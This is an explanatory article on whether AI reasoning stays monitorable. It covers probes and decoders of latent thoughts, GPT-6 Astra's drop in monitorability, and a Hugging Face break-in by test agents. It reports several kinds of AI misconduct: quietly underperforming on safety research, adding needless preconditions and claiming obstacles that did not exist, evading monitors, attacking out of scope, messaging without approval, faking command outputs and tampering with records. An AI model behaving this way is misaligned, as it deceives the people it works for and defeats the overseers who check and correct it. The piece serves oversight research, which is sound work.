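In maths, probes did almost as well on the latent models as on the model that wrote out its reasoning, and monitors that read projected thoughts came close too. On familiar commonsense questions, the monitors of CODI did better than the corresponding monitors of written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily less monitorable, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more.

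Written reasoning helped the monitor in maths because reliance on a hint often left a contradiction in the text. For example, a model might calculate 80 and then answer 60, the number in the hint. The answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of cases with hint reliance and 4% of cases without it. On commonsense questions, the model could write a plausible case for the hinted option because people can argue for several of the options. Only 26% of cases with reliance had an answer that didn't fit the reasoning, compared with 7% of cases without it. When the researchers forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the reliant cases with reasoning from other random questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

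In maths, SIM-CoT's decoder was less useful than the plain projection, even though it was trained to make thoughts readable. In one problem about delivering 600 newspapers, the model gave the hinted answer, 193, while the decoded steps began with "1980-198=1710". That calculation is wrong and contains a number that isn't in the question. An overseer couldn't tell whether the model had reasoned badly or the decoder had mistranslated its reasoning. On commonsense questions, the decoder produced some version of "People ..." for every thought.

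The probes' success is weaker evidence that latent reasoning can be read than it seems, because their decisions depended mostly on the predicted answer token. They were detecting the hint's effect on the answer rather than following the reasoning. With the same subtraction, a probe scored 0.94 on commonsense questions for the model that answered immediately, which had no reasoning to read. For a robot, such a probe might warn an overseer once the model had settled on the push, possibly early enough to stop it, but the overseer wouldn't learn what led to the decision.

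When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the probes to the latent thoughts, the probes still detected some hint reliance, though scores on commonsense questions were generally lower. They also cite *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026), in which probes on the thoughts of a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless.

Monitoring failed most clearly on unfamiliar questions about social situations. The SIM-CoT probe's score fell to 0.53, which is close to chance and below the 0.63 from flagging every answer that matched the hint. The score fell by 0.17 for the CODI probe and by only 0.05 for the probe on written reasoning. Overseers would often face this problem in practice, because a probe must be trained on labelled examples of the misconduct it is meant to catch, and these will rarely cover the situation in which a robot first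 does something dangerous.

### Sentences instead of word lists

A probe detects only the behaviour it was trained on, and projection yields single tokens. Some researchers are trying to translate activations into full sentences. Ferreira and colleagues cite one such attempt, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

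An autoencoder is a pair of networks. One compresses its input and the other tries to restore the input from the compressed version. In this case, the compressed version is a piece of text:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description in words} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h$$

The closer the restored activation $\hat h$ is to the original $h$, the more of $h$'s content the description must have carried. This training needs no human-written explanations, which would be hard to get because nobody knows what most activations mean.

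A continuous thought is also an activation, so the method could in principle apply to it. Ferreira and colleagues did not try this on their latent models. They translated those models' thoughts only with vocabulary projection and SIM-CoT's own decoder.

Accurate restoration doesn't guarantee a true description either. Sheffield and colleagues imagined a similar pair of networks when they argued that text which restores a vector almost perfectly may be only a code. Their networks were part of the reasoning process, while an autoencoder used for inspection is a side decoder, but the same objection applies. The first network could learn to use certain words as signals to the second, and a person would read them with their usual meaning. The description might also include false details that don't help restore the vector. Researchers can guard against these problems by testing what a description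 predicts, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did when they changed the numbers in a question.

### Would larger models stay readable?

The latent reasoners in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, used about six thoughts, and had learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that training on written solutions may be why the arithmetic is readable, and that projection may not work on models that learn to reason in vectors during pre-training.

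Huginn is a looped model that learned from ordinary text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* applied versions of vocabulary projection to it and found neither a steady refinement of the answer nor steps like those in written reasoning. The projections became less meaningful as the number of loops grew. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's states traced regular geometric patterns, but an overseer can't tell from these patterns what the model is working out. Huginn also differs from Coconut and CODI in its architecture, so the difference in training may not explain these results.

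HybridAgent, with up to 14 billion parameters, did almost as well when its vectors were replaced with the nearest words, which suggests that size alone does not necessarily make latent steps unreadable. Its training included reinforcement learning, so some reinforcement learning can evidently leave latent steps close to words. But its training began with the embeddings of written words as targets. The nearest words may also be enough for the model to continue even if they make no sense to a person.

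Reinforcement learning at a much larger scale could weaken that connection to language. A reward for correct answers favours any series of vectors that leads to one, whether or not it resembles a written solution. Coconut can't show what such vectors would look like, because it never learned to use its thoughts well without written solutions. But a model that starts from human text might keep most of its old representations, because those that work don't need replacing. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether hint reliance would remain detectable under this kind of training.

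Longer reasoning would make the backward search less reliable even if each thought stayed as readable as it is now. The search covers ten tokens per thought. With six thoughts, it rarely found a solution to an unrelated problem, but with 1,000 thoughts it would cover 10,000 tokens, and most small numbers would probably appear among them. Researchers would need a stricter test to distinguish the model's steps from coincidences.

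The risk is greater if developers train the model to satisfy a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to disguise written reasoning under such training, and that attacks can fool monitors that read activations. Continuous thoughts might make evasion easier to learn, because gradients can pass directly from a probe's score into the vectors but can't pass directly through a sampled word. This is an inference from how the two kinds of reasoning are trained, and the experiments on Coconut and CODI did not test it.

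Developers could check whether latent thoughts are becoming harder to read by repeating the altered-question test periodically during training and fitting new decoders each time. They can calculate in advance what a thought should change to when the question is a sum, but for a plan to push a box past somebody's feet, they would first have to work out what change in the vectors to expect.

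## What happened to monitoring with GPT-6 Astra?

The latent reasoners in the experiments so far are research models with at most 14 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is one of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means it runs layers several times before producing each token. Since the release, people inside and outside OpenAI have disagreed about whether this extra computation made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

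### The report and OpenAI's reply

The claim about recurrent depth began with a news story rather than an announcement. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered the next day. "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting," he wrote (quoted in TNW, 2026). Presumably he feared that competitors would give up readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI had already done so. According to Fortune (2026), he and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

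This reply implies that Astra loops some layers, but not how many or how often. A model with half as many layers as GPT-4 could run all of them four times and be only twice as deep. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. The ratio also covers only one token, and the depth over a whole answer can be far greater if the loops share cached vectors.

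The public claims about Astra differ a good deal in how well they are supported.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information; OpenAI staff replied that they had limited the looping |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI, from its own tests |
| OpenAI deliberately gave up visibility to gain capability | Press reports that OpenAI had not confirmed when TNW wrote about them |
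| Looping caused the loss of monitorability | Outsiders, by inference |

Even in October, Wang and colleagues described the looped design as something that people had "speculated" about.

Pachocki had promised to write more, and on 6 September he published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on the wider problem. It traces OpenAI's reasoning models to a project in mid-2023, which gave the company confidence that it could train models to form their own chains of thought. He recalls staying at the office one night, thinking less about the benchmark results than about the prospect of machines smarter than people. One section is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand", and he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. So he defended Astra as legible while openly worrying about where such models are heading.

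### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI released Astra with a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

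*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the reasoning of several commercial models and found Astra's the shortest and least repetitive, although it covered the same range of operations as the others. Astra often skipped routine calculations and simple derivations, and it explored fewer alternatives. This gives a monitor less to read, but it can't account for all of the difference in monitorability if Astra scored lower even when both models produced similar amounts of text.

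In the earlier box problem, a model like this might write "18" without first writing "4 + 2 = 6". A missing sum matters little to an overseer, but it matters more if the model no longer writes down the options it considers and rejects, because a bad plan may first appear among them.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* also tested how well other models could use the models' reasoning to solve the same problems. Strong models could use Astra's reasoning almost fully, but weak ones only partly. This suggests that a small model might make a poor monitor for Astra, though spotting misconduct in reasoning is a different task from using it to solve a problem.

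OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can change its written reasoning when instructed to. Suppose someone tells the robot's model to plan its push without mentioning the person near the mark. A model with little control over its reasoning would mention the person anyway if it had to think about them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented this lack of control as reassuring.

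Astra is much better at it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives results from more than 13,000 tasks in the system card. The figures below are for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests from OpenAI's later research, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. But Astra sometimes wrote substantially less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, and its monitorability fell further when OpenAI told it to evade the monitor.

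In those adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. Those tests don't show how often Astra would try to evade monitoring on its own.

OpenAI found no sign of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference depends on what Korbak and colleagues call necessity: if the model has to write out its reasoning to do a hard task and can't hide that reasoning in coded text, some of it must be readable.

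But the limit moves as models improve. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers outside OpenAI found that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems with no written reasoning, and that it does well on questions whose parts depend on one another's answers. Once a model can do a task without written reasoning, a monitor can no longer count on the text to show how the model did it.

### Fewer flags, or fewer violations?

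OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it judged the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be becoming safer as they become harder to monitor.

The two trends are hard to separate if the evidence of better behaviour comes from a monitor. Leaving false alarms aside,

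$$\text{flags} = \text{violations} \times \text{share of violations that the monitor catches}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.6 Sol commits 100 violations and the monitor catches 80% of them, producing 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it committed 50 violations and the monitor still caught 80%, but also if it committed 100 and the monitor caught only 40%. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, but the number of flags isn't enough to confirm it unless the monitor catches the same share of each model's violations. The less the monitor depends on the chain of thought, the smaller this problem is.

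Tests that score a model's actions directly avoid the problem, and one of them was less favourable to Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated computer networks to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of its task. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the researchers told Astra that anything not on their list was out of scope.

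Hacking exercises are very different from ordinary coding work, so Astra could be worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one and better in the other. AISI also found that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before it went beyond them, so the chain of thought in those runs still contained evidence that a monitor could flag.

On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also asked readers to weigh the results alongside the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that Astra can recognise when it is being tested.

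### A failure that the text half revealed

A later discovery shows how much Astra's reasoning reveals when nobody has told it to hide anything. ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a study OpenAI published on 4 November. OpenAI had found that Astra sometimes did less work on AI safety research than it could have, without telling the user. It dropped workable approaches, added needless preconditions or claimed technical obstacles that didn't exist.

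The first signs came on 20 August, two weeks before the release, when some OpenAI researchers complained. One had been using Astra to study sabotage by AI models and had made no progress for days. The project moved quickly once it switched to another model.

OpenAI tested for the problem with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 16% of the items on a hidden checklist in the capability version and 10% in the safety version. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

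OpenAI then removed runs according to what Astra had written and measured the gap again.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without reasoning that stated an intention to hide the reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without reasoning that showed even a brief ethical concern | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked only for a stated intention to hide something would have missed nearly all of the effect. Looking for ethical concerns would have worked much better, since removing the runs that expressed them almost eliminated the gap. The chain of thought therefore did contain evidence, though it was weaker than a stated intention.

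Following up on such clues would take a lot of work. When OpenAI examined its employees' everyday work with Codex, 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety research showed ethical concerns. Astra explicitly decided to reduce its help without saying so in 0.25% of these tasks, so a monitor that flagged every concern would raise about 30 flags for each explicit case. The share of false alarms may be lower than this suggests, because Astra could also have reduced its help without writing down the decision.

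OpenAI considers excessive caution the most likely cause. The gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful. It had risen from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders in that training gave higher scores to quiet underperformance than to open refusal or full effort, although OpenAI has not established that the grader was responsible.

OpenAI found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that the model had a strategy to conceal its abilities or obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the model had not written down. This limitation applies to any model, but it matters more for Astra because OpenAI had already found it less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

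### Capability, architecture or training?

OpenAI's staff at first attributed the loss of monitorability to the models' rising intelligence. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and by then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was a by-product of more capable models, not of "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. Some critics doubted that the reported looping had so little to do with it.

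Both explanations are plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that a more capable model makes fewer intermediate mistakes, so it needs less text to recover from them. A looped model can do more computation before each token, so it may need to write down fewer intermediate results. But the explanations overlap, because looping can also make a model more capable. In experiments by Frey and colleagues, loops alone made a small model much better at predicting maths text. If Astra's designers used loops to raise its intelligence, the explanation "intelligence, not architecture" wrongly separates the two.

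OpenAI's own research has since attributed part of the problem to architecture. On 10 November, the company published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which Korbak co-authored. The study tracks controllability and how well a model reasons without a chain of thought as proxies for monitorability.

The results are easier to follow with one further term. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

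$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. The base model is the model at the end of pre-training.

Pachocki and colleagues found that different causes affect the two quantities:

| What changes | What it can increase |
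|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes to the architecture | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text that models generated | Control over the chain of thought |

Better prediction should reduce the need for written working, because much of the text that people write gives a result without the steps behind it. A model that predicts "18" straight after the box problem has to do both calculations before it writes anything, and training rewards it for predicting correctly. This explanation is an inference, and it would apply to any language model, looped or not.

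Astra's jump in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9% is not good evidence about looping, because the study connects controllability with training and not with architecture. Controllability had also risen about ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence about looping would have to come from the problems that Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. Lower perplexity and a changed architecture would both increase the number of those problems, and looping may itself lower perplexity.

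Pachocki and colleagues call both quantities imperfect proxies but still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Inc. Russia's account of the study adds a commercial motive, saving computation. It cites earlier OpenAI work that found a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. OpenAI's own summary does not list this motive among its four factors, so it is better understood as a reason a company might choose the less readable option than as a separate cause of the decline.

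A cleaner test would compare two models with the same training data and the same perplexity, only one of which loops its layers. The closest public experiment is Wang and colleagues' study of ByteDance's Ouro models. Extra loops lowered monitorability on some tasks, mostly without reducing accuracy. With more loops, the models sometimes treated the user's guess as a check on an answer they had apparently worked out independently, or did not mention the guess.

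That is some evidence that extra loops can reduce monitorability without making a model more capable. But the models tested were tiny compared with commercial ones, and the team's comparison with ordinary models showed no general disadvantage for looped ones. Looping probably contributed to the decline in Astra's monitorability by letting the model do more work without writing it out, and training probably accounts for much of the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much each contributed.

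OpenAI dismissed Korbak around the start of October, before the November study appeared, along with Mikita Balesni (the 2025 paper's other lead author) and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that all three had raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible. Korbak says that his job included communicating with METR, an outside research organisation, and that OpenAI objected to how he did it. Balesni denies sharing company secrets, and Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

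### After Astra

OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that the company didn't define the limit. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the new model's system card, adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the reasoning and the actions. Without a published limit, outsiders can't judge whether the decline came close to it.

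One of AISI's tests suggested that reading the reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. The institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

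OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The reasoning may have made actions that looked suspicious on their own seem justified. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could do little to check this with another company's monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. Exame describes other research in which reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

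Access to the reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect misconduct better, and developers have to measure its effect for each model and each kind of misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. It also describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that no single safeguard has to work every time.

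Readable reasoning is also under pressure outside OpenAI and in models that aren't looped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without written reasoning, and argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect. The post, from 5 December, urges every leading laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to performance without written reasoning in its own models, as OpenAI has done. Base models are trained to reduce perplexity, so a company could rule out recurrent depth and still find that each better base model does more of its reasoning before the first word.

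## Where does the comparison break down?

Astra still writes a chain of thought, so its overseers can read at least part of its reasoning. A model that reasoned only in vectors would be closer to MuZero, but the two would still differ in at least five ways. These differences affect whether MuZero is evidence that such a model would be acceptable, and whether the decoders fitted to MuZero are evidence that people could learn to interpret the model's reasoning. No published work appears to compare the two at length, so most of the comparison is inference from how each system works.

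### Two accidents

Suppose a robot that plans like MuZero has to push a box to a mark. It can go around a pillar in six pushes or through a gap beside the pillar in three, but a worker is kneeling in the gap. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the box reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. It goes through the gap and injures the worker.

In another warehouse, a language-model assistant reasons in continuous thoughts and directs the robots by writing commands. It has been told to get every delivery out by noon. A sensor stops any robot that comes near a person, which causes delays. The assistant switches the sensor off, a robot hits somebody, and the assistant reports that all deliveries left on time.

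Both systems took a harmful shortcut. If both companies saved the trained networks and every vector computed that morning, an investigator could recover the following.

| Question | MuZero-style robot | Latent-reasoning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | The three pushes | The command and the report |
| What else did it consider? | Every sequence of pushes that the search tried | The highest-scoring words for each thought, which may not name an option |
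| How did it compare the options? | Visit counts, predicted rewards and values | No separate scores |
| What did it expect to happen? | A decoded picture, if the states contain enough | Scattered words, or a probe's answer to one question chosen in advance |
| What was it aiming at? | The reward rule, as far as the networks learned it | Its instructions, but no stated reason for the command |

### Named moves and unnamed thoughts

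An investigator can see from the robot's log that the search tried both the gap and the longer way around the pillar, and that it rated the gap higher because it was shorter. With a discount of 0.9 per push, the gap is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the longer way is worth $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

The assistant's thoughts might project to the words "sensor", "off" and "noon". Those words don't show whether the assistant considered and rejected other options, such as sending the robots another way or asking a person. MuZero kept named moves and their scores, so comparing latent reasoning to it makes latent reasoning look easier to oversee than it is.

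MuZero's log can also be nearly empty. MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, and a robot that worked this way would log little more than the policy network's first guess. The assistant's commands are named actions too, and a hybrid model such as HybridAgent writes most of its steps as text. The two systems differ most when the language model reasons in vectors for a long time before it issues a command.

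An investigator can also test either system without reading its vectors, by erasing the worker from the robot's camera image or telling the assistant that the building is empty, and then running the decision again. If the robot's numbers stay the same, the worker had no influence on its choice. The assistant samples its words, so the investigator would have to repeat its test many times. Either test can show that people on the floor made no difference to the decision, but not why.

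### Replaying the moves

The robot's imagined state after three pushes represents a particular arrangement of the box, the floor and the worker. An investigator can put a dummy in the gap, repeat the pushes, and compare the camera image with the decoded prediction. They can also test the route around the pillar, which the robot never took.

A thought has no such reference to check a translation against. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a substitute in arithmetic by altering the questions, since they could calculate what the thoughts should become. But nobody can calculate what the assistant's third thought should become if the deadline moves to one o'clock. A decoder for MuZero is therefore easier to validate than a translator for thoughts, and the clear Go boards that Guei and colleagues decoded are weak evidence that anyone could read a latent reasoner's plans.

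Replaying the moves tests whether the prediction was right, but not what the robot represented. If the decoded picture shows an empty gap and the box knocks the dummy over, the investigator still has to look inside the network to find out whether the latent state or the decoder was wrong, as they would with the assistant.

Researchers can test what a vector inside a network does even if they can't check whether it is true. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran such a test on DeepSeek-14B, an open model that reasons in writing, while it looked for security flaws in code. They trained a probe to detect whether the reasoning identified a flaw and used it to get a direction in the model's activations. They then replaced the activations' component along that direction with its average value.

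The intervention changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It had a clearer effect on whether the model identified a flaw. In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified one, it no longer did. Researchers could try the same kind of test on a continuous thought.

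Some thoughts may also be predictions. If a translator could extract the model's expectation that the robots would finish sooner without the sensor, an investigator could check it in a simulator. But the investigator would still have nothing outside the model to compare with its reason for acting on that expectation.

### Consequences and intentions

The robot's designers wrote its reward, so an investigator can read it and see that it left out people. But the investigator can't tell from the latent states what consequences the robot expected. The designers need a different reward either way, and if the robot didn't predict the collision, they also need a better world model.

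The assistant may have given the command because it believed the floor was empty, or it may have known the risk and put the deadline first. It may also have wanted the sensor off for a reason unrelated to deliveries. The company would give the assistant better information in the first case, retrain it in the second and withdraw it in the third. We can't learn from MuZero how well people can oversee a system whose intentions they can't read, because MuZero's designers supplied its goal.

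An incident in July 2026 shows how much written reasoning can add. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

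The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data through one specified flaw in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages without OpenAI's approval, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' chains of thought suggest that they downloaded Hugging Face's private datasets mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to work out the hidden data, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

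| Reason found in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

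Around 60 of the agents acted mainly to get information about the scorer, and around 30 mainly to get solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. An investigator who saw only the commands couldn't have distinguished that refusal from a failure to notice the opportunity.

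Korbak and colleagues explain why a model's reasoning can contain intentions that don't appear in its answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and doesn't score the reasoning directly, so the reasoning can contain intentions that training would penalise in the answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote "Let's hack" when planning to subvert a task. Penalising such thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent.

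A reward rule describes what training favours, but the trained networks may favour something else, which weakens the contrast with MuZero. If gaps led quickly to the mark throughout training, the robot's policy network might favour gaps even where the way around is better. An investigator who read only the reward rule would miss this, but with MuZero they could also compare the rule with the scores in the search log. The assistant has no written rule that covers everything its training taught it to pursue.

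### Starting from human text

A language model should be easier to read than MuZero in one respect, because it first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Korbak and colleagues argue that this training gives it a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use written reasoning much as people use language. MuZero's networks start from random weights and learn from their own play, so their vectors have no initial connection to words.

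Their argument is about words, but the arithmetic Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered suggests that some of this tendency remains in continuous thoughts. An investigator could list the words closest to the assistant's thoughts within minutes, but would first have to train a decoder for the robot.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that a model's vectors might stay close to words because a useful model has to produce essays, emails and code. Concepts far from human ones would take extra work to translate, and if the model's concepts are close to human ones, it gains less by reasoning in vectors instead of text. The essay also gives the opposing argument that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors consisted of symbols for human speech sounds. It leaves the question open because the answer depends on how well human concepts suit intelligent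 thought.

Further training could weaken the connection in any case. According to Korbak and colleagues, earlier training shaped models almost entirely through data that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes lacks this human influence, and earlier research suggests it can make a model's text drift from legible English.

The agents' messages in the Hugging Face incident show that text can be hard to follow even when it still consists of English words. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the hidden data by illegitimate means. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents wrote the messages as folder names, which limited their length, so the messages may be terse more because of the channel than because of training. But Wijk and colleagues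 also found the agents' private reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context.

MuZero's states have a different connection to things people understand. As long as the reward depends on where the box is, the robot's states have to track the box, however long training continues. Ye and colleagues reconstructed Atari screens from a frozen agent's encoding of the present screen, although no human text had shaped that encoding. The assistant's thoughts about deliveries may be tied to the world in a similar way, but its reasons for ignoring a risk are not. Training could therefore erode the language model's initial advantage, and the erosion could be worst for the thoughts an overseer most wants to read.

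### What oversight was there to lose?

No published account appears to describe anyone using MuZero's rollouts to supervise it, so its designers didn't remove a safeguard that was in use. Developers who replaced a language model's written reasoning with vectors would be removing one, so MuZero's history can't show how harmful that change would be.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the material. They relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and used the chains of thought to find out what those agents knew and intended.

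At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. The analysis found few cases of agents reasoning about how to deceive people rather than automated checks, and the reasoning in those cases was weak.

The reasoning was also useful where the record of actions was false. Some agents learned to fake the output of their own commands. One ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but its transcript shows "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. At least 96 transcripts contain faked outputs, all apparently small tests. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought.

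A MuZero-style robot that can only push boxes has no way to forge its search log, but an assistant with access to a computer might be able to forge its command log. If the assistant reasoned in vectors, an investigator would also lack the written reasoning that could expose the forgery.

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the incident was easier to understand because the models communicated and reasoned in natural language. He warned that future models may do most or all of their reasoning in activations. But reading the text was far from enough. The investigators had to rely on AI analysts that were often wrong or overconfident, and they didn't learn about the faked outputs until their third visit. Much of what they learned also came from the agents' messages to one another, which latent reasoners might still write in words.

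Outsiders can read much less of this evidence. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed the public report to quote only thirty snippets of reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest.

### Unfaithful text can still be evidence

If written reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, an overseer may lose less when vectors replace the text than the Hugging Face case suggests. Li, Ma and colleagues cite studies, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as showing that plausible reasoning can omit or misrepresent what drove an answer. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, a model trained to exploit hints usually contradicted its written working in maths when it relied on a hint.

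Researchers often overlook the problem. According to Li, Ma and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Barez and colleagues found that roughly 25% of the papers it covered treated written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable.

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested hints on DeepSeek-14B. They took 398 multiple-choice questions and added to each a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. The model chose that option 112 times. In a smaller set selected for closer study, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert. A chain of thought can mention the expert without describing how the hint affected the answer, so the team looked for where in the network the hint had its effect.

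They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead came back:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the hinted one. If copying the activations at some point restored the correct answer's lead in cases where the hint had changed the answer, but not in comparison cases, that point would be a good candidate for where the hint acted. None of the seven tests isolated such a point, so they left open whether the text was faithful.

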